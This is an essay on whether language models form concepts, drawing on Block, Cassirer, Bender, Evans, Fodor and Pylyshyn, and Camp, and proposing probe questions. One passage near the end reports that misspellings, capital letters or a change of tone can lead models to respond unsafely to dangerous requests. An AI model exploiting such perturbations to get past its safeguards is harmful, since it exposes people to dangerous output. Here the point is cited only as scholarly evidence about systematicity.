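# Whether language models form concepts or only map inputs to fixed responses

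## What it would mean for a model only to map inputs to responses

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models explain photosynthesis, translate contracts and write working software, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about how they do this. Some hold that the models have formed concepts, while others hold that they only map inputs to fixed responses, but so many of them that the result looks like thought.

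A concept, defined broadly enough for both sides, is a representation or ability that a system can apply to new cases, combine with other concepts and express in more than one way. Someone who has the concept of a debt can recognise one in an unfamiliar contract, make sense of the phrase "a forgiven debt", and explain the idea without using the word. A fixed mapping links inputs to responses, but only for the inputs it arose from or inputs that resemble them on the surface. A vending machine that drops a chocolate bar whenever someone presses B4 has only a fixed mapping. Before computers existed, the philosopher Ernst Cassirer drew a similar contrast between signs and symbols.

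### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The cuts need not follow meaning. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner give the example of GPT-4's tokeniser, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, takes in the number 940 as one token and 941 as two.

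The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The weights, also called parameters, are the network's settings and are the same for every text. The activations are the values the network computes with those weights as it processes a particular text. In the usual design, the transformer, a mechanism called attention lets the activations for one token draw on those for others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers for "it" can take up information from "class". The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "To be or not to", most of the probability may fall on "be". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

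Developers set the weights by training. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token across text that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Posttraining adjusts them further, on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

Let *w* stand for the weights and *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ for the tokens of a prompt. The network computes

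*p* = *f*_w(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ),

where *p* lists one probability for each token in the vocabulary. Any language model is therefore a mapping from inputs to outputs, and so is a pocket calculator. If the sceptic means no more than this, the sceptic is right and has told us nothing. Two programs can compute the same function in different ways: one finds 7 × 8 in a stored multiplication table, the other adds 7 eight times, and within the limits of the table their answers never differ. The dispute about concepts concerns how *f*_w is organised inside.

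A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same question. Ordinary use does not change the weights, but the activations depend on the whole prompt, including any text before the question. For example, a user can invent a word, define it, and ask for a sentence that contains it. Researchers use the term in-context learning for a model's ability to pick up a task from examples or definitions in the prompt. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper on whether such systems have mental states, cites work by Wei and colleagues from 2022 as evidence that models can learn new tasks this way without changing their weights. A device with one canned reply per question could not do this, but the model could still be using some form of lookup, because a machine that only searches a list can also take all the preceding text into account.

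### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described such a machine. He was arguing against a refined version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses by teletype and tries to tell a machine from a person. The refined version defines intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to whatever someone types. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, which a dull person has as much as a bright one.

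The set of conversations that two parties could type within an hour is enormous but finite, because only finitely many letter strings can be typed in that time. A large and clever team could go through the set and keep the conversations in which one party's contributions are all sensible. For example, the team might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would have given. A machine stores this collection. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine searches for the conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge replies with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues in this way until the hour is up.

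Such a machine would respond sensibly to anything. Its replies would depend on the whole conversation so far, and because it chooses at random, the same opening may get a different reply next time. Its store would include conversations in which the judge teaches it an invented word and it then uses the word correctly. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows is that of its programmers.

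Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on the processing that produces the behaviour, a view he called psychologism. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes as an opponent, had claimed that a Martian or a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a speaker should be credited with a speaker's implicit knowledge, however different its mechanism. Block agreed that Martians whose minds worked on quite different principles might be fully intelligent, and that denying this would be chauvinism. He concluded only that at least one way of producing replies, searching through a store of them, excludes intelligence.

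Block's argument relies on the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" rather than a new one, because the ordinary meaning already allows that a performance can mislead. He gives the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by using each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops admiring Jones's chess, without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

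Block's argument may still apply to language models, even though nobody wrote their replies in advance. He added that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because the fault is its elementary processing. He did not claim to know what richer processing would consist of, but thought it might have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem-solving and learning. The example is a clear case of something that is not a mind, but it leaves open how different a system must be before it counts as having thoughts or concepts.

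### The size of a complete table

Block considered the objection that his machine would be too large to exist. He cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences per hour. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was attacking a definition, and that a counterexample to a definition need only be logically possible. He added that the laws of nature might permit the machine, for instance if matter somewhere can be divided without limit, and that a vocabulary of 850 words would make a smaller version easier to build.

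A claim about actual models has to respect actual limits. Suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different prompts exactly 20 tokens long is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. For comparison, Mistral (2026), a French developer, lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its model Mistral Large 4, which is about 10¹². Let every parameter hold a complete entry of the table, prompt and reply together, which is absurdly generous. The table would then cover about one prompt in 10⁸². It would already fail at prompts of three tokens, of which there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴, and GPT-4's tokeniser spends three tokens on the word "metaphysics". Mistral Large 4 accepts prompts of up to a million tokens.

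Most of those 10⁹⁴ prompts are gibberish, so it may be fairer to count only the sensible ones. Block's arbitrary figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences is still about a thousand times the number of parameters. It also leaves out any conversation before the sentence.

So no language model is a complete table. This does not show that models have concepts, because a system can work without a table and still have no concepts. Block's example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program of about two hundred lines that imitates a psychotherapist. It looks for keywords and ranks them. "Father" outranks "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" brings up a stock reply about fathers. It also swaps pronouns, so it can turn "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" ELIZA can accept any sentence because it ignores nearly everything in it, and it can produce sentences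 that nobody stored, but it has no concept of a father.

Block credits Daniel Dennett with a proposal to save the behavioural definition by requiring a system to produce sensible replies without a search that grows explosively. Block replied that the definition would then no longer be purely behavioural, since it would set a condition on what happens inside the system. He also doubted that people would meet the condition, because human thinking may only postpone the explosive growth for long enough to be useful.

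A partial table is also possible, and it is the more serious worry for a language model. Millière and Buckner noted in 2024 that GPT-4's training text probably included a large part of the internet, with dialogues from hundreds of millions of people. They also cited experiments in which neural networks memorised random labels for millions of items, where there was no principle to learn. A language model could answer many common questions from memory in the same way. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) cite studies reporting that models reproduce some training passages word for word, but also generate text that their training corpus does not contain and have a limited capacity to memorise. They conclude that language models are not literally machines of Block's kind, which is sound but modest, since ELIZA is not one either.

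### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. It described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, guided by probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". Bender later explained that "stochastic" means the output follows a probability distribution, so the model parrots "but not verbatim". She was correcting the many readers who had taken the parrot to be a copying machine, in an interview published as the article *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). In a February 2026 interview with El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna*, she still maintained that language models manipulate only form. Neither novel sentences nor the arithmetic above counts against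 this view, because it does not depend on a table.

The 2021 paper bases the charge on two grounds, one experimental and one of principle. Models of the time, such as Google's BERT, scored well on tests of language understanding, but their apparent understanding disappeared when researchers removed accidental cues from the test items. The same check can be run on newer models, and the result for BERT does not automatically apply to them. The argument from principle is that a language pairs forms with meanings, and a model cannot learn the meanings from training text that contains only the forms. On this view, the output impresses us as coherent because readers habitually infer an author's intention behind any text. No test score could refute this argument, because it depends on whether text alone can connect words to what they are about, which philosophers call the problem of grounding.

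A cruder argument often accompanies these two: that a system trained to predict tokens can only be predicting tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out posttraining and assumes that the training objective fully describes what the system does. Predicting the next token of a worked sum may require only the statistics of digits, or it may require doing the sum, but the objective is the same in both cases.

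A sceptic can accept that models go beyond their training text but argue that they only interpolate, succeeding on cases sufficiently similar to training cases and becoming unreliable elsewhere. The evidence for this is that performance can collapse after a superficial change in a task's wording. The argument depends on what "similar" means. If the cases are similar only in wording, the sceptic has described a shallow mechanism, but if they have something in common beneath the wording, then treating them alike is a large part of what people do when they apply a concept.

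### Four explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether 2024 was a leap year and "29 February" when asked which day followed 28 February 2024. Four kinds of mechanism could produce these answers.

The model may have memorised each of these inputs together with its response, which is plausible for a recent year that many web pages discuss.

A model that only maps inputs to responses may rely on surface generalisation, responding to wording or form that the prompt shares with training examples. For example, "Was 2024 a leap year?" closely resembles the same question about 2020 or 2016, so the model gives the same answer.

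The model may have a bundle of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules that each work within their own range but share no common representation. One rule could link leap years to the Summer Olympics, and another could check whether a year's last two digits are divisible by four. A similar rule in grammar makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. It works for "The keys are" but fails for "The keys to the cabinet are", where the nearest noun is "cabinet". Linguists use such sentences to detect systems that rely on this rule.

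Or the model may have a reused representation. One internal state would represent the fact that the year has an extra day, and the model would use that state to answer every question that depends on this fact, however the question is worded.

The four are indistinguishable for 2024 but not for 2300, because century years have a leap day only if they are divisible by 400.

| Explanation | Is 2300 a leap year? | Which day follows 28 February 2300? |
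|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | "No", if the training text happened to list it | A guess, unless the training text contained this question too |
| Surface generalisation | "Yes", from the likeness to 2000 | "29 February", from the likeness to 2024 |
| Bundle of heuristics | "No", from a rule about centuries that the words "leap year" set off | "29 February", from the rule about the last two digits |
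| Reused representation | "No" | "1 March" |

The third row is the most informative. A model that says 2300 is not a leap year and then gives it a 29 February has the right rule when it answers the first question but cannot access it when it answers the second. A test that asked only the first question would miss this failure.

The table is simplified. A model relying on surface likeness would answer "no" if it matched the year to 1900 instead of 2000, and a model with a large enough bundle of rules would get both answers right. A model that reuses one representation could still fail for an unrelated reason, such as how its tokeniser splits the number. Two questions about one year are therefore weak evidence either way. More varied questions help, and so does examining the model's internal states. If both answers depend on a single state, altering that state should change both.

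A model need not work the same way on every task. Most adults recall 7 × 8 from memory but have to work out 17 × 24. A model might likewise store capital cities as pairs, do arithmetic with a set of heuristics (for which there is some direct evidence), and reuse a representation of what a debt is. It might also use one mechanism for familiar instances of a concept and another for strange ones. How often real models mix mechanisms in this way is an empirical question, and a result about leap years would not establish how a model handles debts.

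## Cassirer's distinction between signs and symbols

Block left open what a thinking system would do differently from his lookup machine. Ernst Cassirer had given an answer in 1944, in *An Essay on Man*, a book on his philosophy of culture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Cassirer (1874-1945)* calls him the most prominent, and the last, Neo-Kantian philosopher of the twentieth century. Neo-Kantians developed Immanuel Kant's view that the mind helps shape whatever it knows. Cassirer extended this view to language, myth, art and religion as well as science, and called them all symbolic forms. He distinguished signs from symbols to explain how human culture differs from animal life, so the distinction needs some adaptation before it can apply to a computer program.

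### A third link between stimulus and response

Cassirer started from the work of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every species lives in a world of its own. A fly's world contains only "fly things", and a biologist can work out what they are by studying the fly's anatomy. Every animal has a receptor system, which takes in stimuli, and an effector system, which reacts to them. Together they form what Uexküll called the functional circle.

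Cassirer argued that humans have a third system, the symbolic system, between the receptors that take in stimuli and the effectors that respond to them. An animal responds to a stimulus directly, but a slow and complicated process of thought delays a person's response. Someone who hears a fire alarm may run, but may also remember that the caretaker tests it on Tuesdays. Cassirer thought that people could no longer confront the world except through words, images, stories and rites. He proposed replacing the old definition of man as the rational animal with *animal symbolicum*, the symbolic animal, because a myth or a poem is symbolic without being an exercise of reason.

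The important question is whether the intermediate link between input and response functions as a symbol. Delay alone is a poor test of this. Cassirer conceded that animals can also react indirectly, and mentioned chimpanzees that had learned to accept tokens in place of food. Block's machine would be no more intelligent if it waited ten seconds before each reply. A transformer's calculation is long, but a long calculation can still implement a fixed association.

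### The bell, the drawer and the horse

Cassirer used "sign" and "signal" interchangeably. He called signals "operators" and symbols "designators", terms he took from the American philosopher Charles Morris. A signal sets off a response. A symbol stands for something, and a person can understand it without doing anything. He added that a signal belongs to the physical world, while a symbol has only a "functional value", meaning that a sound or mark is a symbol because of what people do with it.

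The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to react to a bell as they react to food, and some writers saw an analogy with human symbolism. Cassirer thought the dogs' reactions and human symbolism were opposites. The experimenter has made the bell part of the dog's feeding situation, much as the smell of meat is. The dog cannot use the bell to mention yesterday's dinner or to ask whether dinner is coming.

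Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist who studied animal behaviour, told Cassirer about a less artificial case. A major had a dog that grew excited whenever he prepared to go for a walk. One day, as an experiment, the major put on his hat and took his cane without intending to leave, and the dog stayed quietly in its corner. Pfungst found that before going out, the major always rattled a desk drawer where he kept valuable papers, to check that it was locked. He had not done so this time. The dog had been waiting for the rattle and paid no attention to the hat and cane.

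Cassirer's other example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and even extract cube roots, stamping out the answers with his hoof. A committee of psychologists and other scientists found that Hans was reacting to his owner's small involuntary movements, and could not answer when the owner was absent or did not understand the question.

In both cases the investigators removed one cue and left everything else in place. The major did this by accident, and researchers did it when they removed unintended cues from BERT's test items. This method can expose a signal that nobody suspected, but it cannot establish that a performance is symbolic, because another cue may remain.

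Cassirer did not think that all animal behaviour was of this kind. He accepted Wolfgang Köhler's evidence that chimpanzees sometimes solve problems by insight, and he granted animals a "practical imagination and intelligence" that extends to inventing tools. On his view, therefore, problem-solving is not evidence of symbols. He thought animals lacked propositional language. Köhler had reported that chimpanzees express rage, grief and pleasure with a wide range of sounds and gestures, but never designate or describe an object. Cassirer called this difference between emotional and propositional language the real landmark between the human and the animal world.

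### Helen Keller and Laura Bridgman

Cassirer's main evidence for the move from signals to symbols comes from two deaf and blind American children. Helen Keller's teacher, Anne Sullivan, described the decisive morning in an 1887 letter, when Keller was nearly seven. Sullivan had been spelling words into Keller's hand with a finger alphabet, and Keller had learned to connect some of them with particular things. While washing, Keller wanted to know the name for water, and Sullivan spelled it. After breakfast they went to the pump house, where Keller held her mug under the spout. As cold water ran over one of Keller's hands, Sullivan spelled w-a-t-e-r into the other.

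Keller dropped the mug and stood still. She spelled "water" several times, asked for the names of the ground, the pump and the trellis, and then asked for Sullivan's name. She learned thirty new words within a few hours. She also began to give up her old gestures as soon as she had words to replace them.

Cassirer argued that before the episode at the water pump, Keller had only a set of fixed associations, and that adding more would never have taught her what speech is. At the pump, she discovered that everything has a name. From then on, she used words as a general instrument of thought rather than as a series of separate tricks.

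Laura Bridgman, who had learned a finger alphabet about fifty years earlier, reached the same point less dramatically. One of her teachers, Miss Drew, remembered a meal at which Bridgman demanded the name of every article she touched, keeping Miss Drew so busy that someone else had to help the other children. Bridgman also greeted each person she knew with a particular noise. After Miss Drew married and became Mrs Morton, she signed a letter to Bridgman with her old name. Bridgman objected to the signature and said she must now find another noise for her teacher. Cassirer concluded that the noise had become a name, because it now designated the same woman in a new relationship.

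This evidence is weaker than Cassirer's use of it suggests. The Keller story depends on one witness. Sullivan wrote promptly, but she was Keller's teacher, and her statement that Keller had learned "that everything has a name" is an interpretation. By Sullivan's account, Keller had asked for the name of water before breakfast, by pointing and patting her teacher's hand, so the scene at the pump may have sped up a change that was already under way. The thirty words and the abandoned gestures are better evidence than the "new light" that Sullivan saw in Keller's face.

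Bridgman's new noise is ambiguous too. She may have understood that people can change names when circumstances require it, but she may equally have believed that each name has exactly one correct noise. Cassirer himself regarded such a rigid belief as an early stage in a child's understanding of words.

### Four marks of symbolic thought

Cassirer's best-known criterion for symbols is universal applicability, meaning that people can use them to name anything, including things nobody has named before. A large vocabulary does not meet this standard, since Keller could have kept learning associations indefinitely without any of them becoming symbols. The size of a language model's vocabulary, or the number of topics it can discuss, is therefore weak evidence that it forms concepts, and its use of a newly invented word is better evidence.

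A symbol, unlike a signal, can also vary in form. Pavlov's dog waits for one particular sound, whereas a person can express the same thought in German or in English, and in several ways within English. Cassirer called this variability the necessary correlate of universality. He acknowledged that people are slow to notice it. Children are often confused when they learn that one thing has different names in different languages, because they tend to think that a thing is what it is called. In mythical thought, he added, a prayer fails if the worshipper uses the wrong name for the god.

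Cassirer accepted that animals can respond to relations. Köhler had trained chimpanzees to choose the larger of two boxes, and they would choose a box that they had earlier rejected as the smaller of another pair, so they were responding to relative size rather than to a particular box. Cassirer also accepted the result of an experiment by Nadia Kohts, in which a chimpanzee picked out every object of a given colour from a very mixed collection. But he reserved for human beings the ability to consider a relation apart from the things that stand in it, as geometry does. A geometer can work out that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C, whatever the letters stand for.

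Elsewhere Cassirer contrasts handling a thing with representing it. He describes someone who can row along a river and follow every turn, but cannot draw a map of it. The example comes from the ethnography of his day, which generalised about "primitive" peoples, and is unreliable as a description of any real people. The contrast is still useful because someone with a map can answer questions that never arose while rowing, such as which two bends lie closest together over land.

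The remaining mark is the ability to think about what is merely possible. Cassirer took it from Kant, who held that the difference between the actual and the possible exists only for a mind like ours. An animal responds to what is there, while a divine intellect would create whatever it thought of. Cassirer's evidence came from the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who studied patients with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain injury. A patient whose right side was paralysed could truthfully say "I can write with my left hand", but he could not say "I can write with my right hand" and refused even to repeat it after the physician. Goldstein reported that such patients managed everyday tasks well but could not deal with situations they had to imagine.

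Cassirer inferred from the cases that abstract thought depends on symbols. They do not prove this, because one injury can damage two abilities even if neither depends on the other. His argument from the history of science is better. Galileo based his theory of motion on a body free of all external forces, which nobody could ever observe. Mathematicians long treated negative and imaginary numbers as fictions or mysteries, and in Cassirer's view they accepted them only when they recognised that mathematics is a theory of symbols and not of things.

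### The marks as questions for a language model

Goldstein's test cannot be applied directly to language models. A model will repeat "I can write with my right hand" when asked, but a tape recorder can also repeat it, so repetition is not evidence that the model forms concepts. A better test is to ask the model what would follow if a false statement were true. The other marks must also be adapted, and the table does this for the concept of a debt.

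| Mark | A question for a language model | What a fixed mapping would do |
|---|---|---|
| Universal applicability | Call a debt that both parties have forgotten a "drell". Is the £5 in this story a drell? | Ignore the new word, or treat it as a familiar word that looks like it |
| Variability of expression | Which of these sentences means that Ana owes Ben £20? | Prefer "Ben owes Ana £20", which has the same words, to "They will be quits once £20 has gone from her to him" |
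| Relations apart from their instances | An arrow means "owes £10 to". Given P → Q and Q → R, who can drop out without anybody gaining or losing? | Succeed with a story about friends and a restaurant bill, but fail when only letters and arrows are left |
| Thought about the merely possible | Suppose that every unpaid debt halved each year. When should a borrower who wants to pay as little as possible repay? | Recommend paying early, which is sensible advice about real debts |

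The correct answer about the arrows is Q, because P can pay R directly. The borrower in the last row should wait as long as possible. Tests with altered rules take this kind of question much further.

The questions test different explanations of a model's success. A model that relied on stored pairs would have no entry for "drell". One that relied on surface generalisation would get the paraphrase wrong, because the misleading sentence looks more like the original than the correct one does. A bundle of heuristics could handle both and still fail on the arrows or the shrinking debts, because there is no reason to expect rules for ordinary loans to work there. Block's machine would pass, and a model with enough heuristics might too, so Cassirer's marks give good reasons to attribute symbols to a model but don't prove that it has them.

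### What Peirce and Langer meant by the same words

Writers on language models use "sign" and "symbol" in ways that conflict with Cassirer's. For the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, a symbol is one kind of sign. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) sets out his scheme. An icon represents its object by resembling it, an index is a mark the object has left, such as a fingerprint, and a symbol represents its object by convention.

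*Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes Peirce's symbol as a sign whose connection to its object is arbitrary, so people have to learn it. Smoke is often a sign of fire, but patterns of smoke can become symbols for people who use smoke signals. Pavlov's bell is also arbitrary and learned, since it doesn't resemble food and the dog has to learn the link, yet for Cassirer it is a standard example of a signal, not a symbol. Evidence that a system has learned an arbitrary link between a word and something else therefore cannot show that it has symbols in Cassirer's sense.

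The American philosopher Susanne Langer was much closer to Cassirer. The Cassirer scholar Luft notes that she used Cassirer's ideas about symbolism in her aesthetics. In *Philosophy in a New Key* (1942), she also distinguished signs from symbols. A sign alerts someone to its object, while a symbol lets them think about the object whether or not it is present. A dog that hears its master's name looks for the master, but a person who hears the name may ask, "What about him?" Langer treated the ability to think about absent things as central, whereas Cassirer gave more weight to the range and flexibility of the whole symbol system.

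Computer scientists use "symbol" in yet another sense, for any item that a program manipulates by rules. *Machines of Meaning* cites the computer scientist Luc Steels, who considered mixing this sense with the linguistic one among the biggest terminological confusions in the history of science. A language model's tokens are symbols in the computer scientist's sense, but that doesn't show whether the model uses symbols in Cassirer's sense.

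### Published applications to language models

Hardly anyone has applied Cassirer's distinction to language models, so the table above is mostly a reconstruction. *Symbolic Forms in the Digital Age* (Kuznetsov, 2025) applies Cassirer's philosophy to emojis, memes and the algorithms that select what people see on social media, and complains that scholars have "rarely engaged systematically" with such algorithms. *Machine, organism and language* (Pasquinelli, 2026) names Cassirer as an inspiration, but it is a history of the ideas behind artificial intelligence. Pasquinelli argues that these systems automate patterns already present in human cooperation, the division of labour and culture.

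*Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who divided a sign into a signifier, such as a sound, and a signified, the idea that goes with it. The paper compares the signifier to a token and the signified to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network. A model looks up the same initial list every time the token occurs, so in Cassirer's terms this pairing is a fixed association, like those Keller had before the pump. Anything symbolic would have to come from what the later layers do with the numbers.

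Picca (2025), in *Not Minds, but Signs*, argued that language models mainly recombine and circulate linguistic forms based on probabilities, and that it is a mistake to regard them as cognitive systems. His "signs" are linguistic forms in general, not Cassirer's signals, so the title does not imply that models, like the dog, respond only to signals. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) defends the related position that a model's text is intelligible because it reactivates regularities that people have built up in writing, not because the model understands anything. The model automates the production of suitable text, but readers still interpret it.

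A reader can treat something as a symbol even if it was not one for its producer, as when wind and rain happen to scratch a word into a rock. But explaining why a model's text makes sense to us does not settle whether the model has concepts. Human authors also rely on regularities that earlier writers established, and their readers also have to interpret what they write.

### A difference in kind with a gradual beginning

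Cassirer says that signals and symbols belong to "two different universes of discourse". He also says that a child passes from a practical to a symbolic attitude slowly and continuously, but then describes Keller's passage as a sudden revolution. These statements are compatible if he means that development can be gradual while its result is of a new kind. He does separate the question of how speech arose from the question of what it is, and he compares the appearance of speech to a biological mutation.

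The reply protects the distinction but makes it less useful for classification. If the passage from signs to symbols is gradual, some children, and perhaps some machines, will be partway through it, and Cassirer gives no rule for classifying them. His own cases suggest that the marks of symbolic thought do not all appear at once. Bridgman demanded names for everything, but a footnote describes her trouble with imaginary situations after she had acquired language. When her teacher read her a sum asking how much cider she could buy for one dollar if a barrel cost four, she replied that she could not give much for cider, because it was very sour. She was also puzzled that the author of the arithmetic book had known she was there.

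A language model might show a similarly uneven profile, perhaps with other gaps. Reporting which marks it meets, and for which concepts, would then be more informative than declaring whether it had crossed into the human world. The fact that models are trained gradually doesn't count against either answer, since Cassirer's account allows a new kind of ability to emerge from small steps.

### Reference and the material of the senses

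The greatest difficulty is objective reference, the requirement that a symbol designate something. No list of behaviours guarantees that a system meets it. Cassirer held that chimpanzees lack symbols because their sounds and gestures never designate objects. When Keller asked for the name of the pump, she pointed at it, so nobody doubted what she meant. Correct answers to all four questions about debts show that a model can relate words to other words in the right way, but a sceptic such as Emily Bender can accept this result and still deny that any of the words refer to debts.

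Cassirer's wider theory makes the requirement a little less strict. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), he distinguished three functions of symbols. In myth, the expressive function does not separate symbol from object, so the dancer who puts on the god's mask is the god. In ordinary language, the representational function connects symbols with things. In mathematics and theoretical science, the significative function lets symbols refer to other symbols. A system trained only on text might therefore use symbols in this last way, at least when it does algebra. However, Cassirer thought the significative function develops beyond the representational one, and he does not describe a mind that begins with it.

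Defenders of language models can find more support in what Cassirer says about the senses. Keller became highly educated without sight or hearing. Cassirer took this to refute the theory that every idea is a faint copy of a sense impression, and concluded that symbolic thought depends on form, not material. He held that a person can build a world of symbols "out of the poorest and scantiest materials", so text might be enough material for a language model to build one.

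In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, Rapaport (2007) argued from Keller's case that a computer could come to understand language as she did. The Chinese Room is John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating characters he cannot read. Searle held that such manipulation, or syntax, can never supply meaning. Rapaport replied that people have no direct access to things either, only to internal representations of them. He argued that once a mind contains both words and representations of things, the link between a word and its meaning is a link between parts of one system, which a computer can process. On this account, learning that everything has a name allowed Keller to sort the contents of her mind into words, objects and the naming relations between them.

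Rapaport illustrated this with SNePS, a program that stores knowledge as a network of linked nodes. To represent the fact that humans are mammals, SNePS uses one node for the word "humans" and a separate node for the class that the word expresses. The philosopher Jason Ford objected that Keller had never been in a Chinese room. In *Yes, She Was!*, Rapaport (2010) described Ford's charge as a claim that Rapaport and Searle used "syntax" and "semantics" differently. He answered that Ford had misunderstood the theory.

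Even if Rapaport is right about Keller, a language model's position differs from hers. Keller's representative of water came from years of drinking it, washing in it and spilling it before she could name it. She had touch, taste and smell, needs of her own, and a teacher who could spell the word into one hand while water ran over the other. SNePS is designed to separate words from concepts, but a model trained only on text has to form any such separation itself from what other people have written. Keller's case shows that a mind can manage without sight and hearing, but it doesn't settle the central question in the dispute over grounding, which is whether a mind can manage with no senses at all.

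## Other criteria for having a concept

Philosophers after Cassirer have disagreed about what having a concept requires, and the answer affects how much it matters that a language model has no senses. Some looked at how a thinker combines ideas, some at what a thinker can infer from them, and others at how a thinker is connected to the things it thinks about. Two people who agree about everything a model does can therefore still disagree about whether it has concepts.

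### Recombining the parts of a thought

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, under which anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, a person who can think that Ana is in debt and that Ben is tall must also be able to think that Ben is in debt and that Ana is tall. If they cannot, they have no separate concept of being in debt, only an undivided thought about Ana.

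This differs from a set of stored pairs in how much has to be stored. A thinker with concepts can build a hundred thoughts from ten names and ten predicates. A thinker who relied on ready-made thoughts would have to store all hundred, plus ten more to think as much about an eleventh person.

Philosophers disagree about which combinations of concepts a thinker must be able to form. "The number seven is in debt" is grammatical, but it is unclear what thought it expresses. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version of Evans's constraint and defends a weaker version. Tests of language models can avoid the dispute by using only combinations that people find intelligible.

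In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar idea against neural networks. People who understand "dogs chase cats" also understand "cats chase dogs". This property is called systematicity. A symbolic system can handle both sentences because it builds them from the same parts by the same rule. Nothing in the design of a neural network ensures this, so a network might learn one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks of the usual kind were not good models of the mind.

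Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, replied that trained networks now show much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn said they lacked. Language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training text, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. The reply concedes that even perfectly systematic training data does not reliably make a network generalise systematically, and that a newer architecture does not fix this. Scale helps, together with meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems until it becomes better at generalising from new ones. So Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity, but it does not follow that a trained network lacks it.

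Language models are still not fully systematic. Griffiths and colleagues note that misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which looks more like piecemeal habit than a systematic grasp of danger. They add that people are not perfectly systematic either, since their beliefs about the world can distort their judgement of whether an argument is valid. An ability can be real even if it comes from others, as when children learn a language from people who already speak it. This is a reply to sceptics who may object that the models took their systematicity from people by learning from language, mathematics and computer code.

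A model would fail this criterion if it could work out who should repay whom after "Ana lent Ben £20" but not after "Ben lent Ana £20". A model's text can reveal such a failure, but it is weaker evidence of success, because writing a sentence is easier than thinking the thought it expresses. Asking the model what follows from a sentence is a better test than asking it to produce the sentence, although Block's lookup machine would have those answers stored too.

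The American philosopher Elisabeth Camp's distinction between systematicity and compositionality explains this limit. Systematicity concerns the range of things a system can represent, while compositionality concerns whether it represents them by reusing parts that keep their content from one combination to the next. A model's text answers are direct evidence of that range, but only indirect evidence that it reuses such parts.

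### Independence from the present stimulus

Camp also pointed out that a creature can satisfy Evans's constraint in only a weak sense. Suppose an animal can see that a fruit is green and that a bug is blue. It would register a blue fruit if it saw one, so in a sense it can recombine fruit and blue. But it may be unable to think of a blue fruit until it sees one. Or it may see one and not use the information, even when a short inference from what it already knows would be enough to work out what to do. Camp regarded generality as more substantial when a thinker can form new combinations relatively independently of the current stimulus.

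The condition concerns what a thinker can represent once something has prompted its thinking, so a language model does not fail it merely because it computes nothing until it receives text. Human thoughts have triggers too. The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives the example of a medical chatbot whose user reports a rash. The chatbot might hypothesize that the user has shingles and choose its next questions to test this. The user has not mentioned shingles, so the hypothesis goes beyond the input. A model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers depends even less on the user's input, because more and more of the text it responds to is its own.

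A system would fail the criterion of using a concept unprompted if it could discuss shingles only after someone else mentioned the disease. Asking well-chosen questions is evidence that a system can do more than this, but a transcript may not settle the matter. Suppose someone asks a model to think of an animal and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. The same transcript could result whether the model chose an otter at the start or chose no animal and only kept each answer consistent with the earlier ones.

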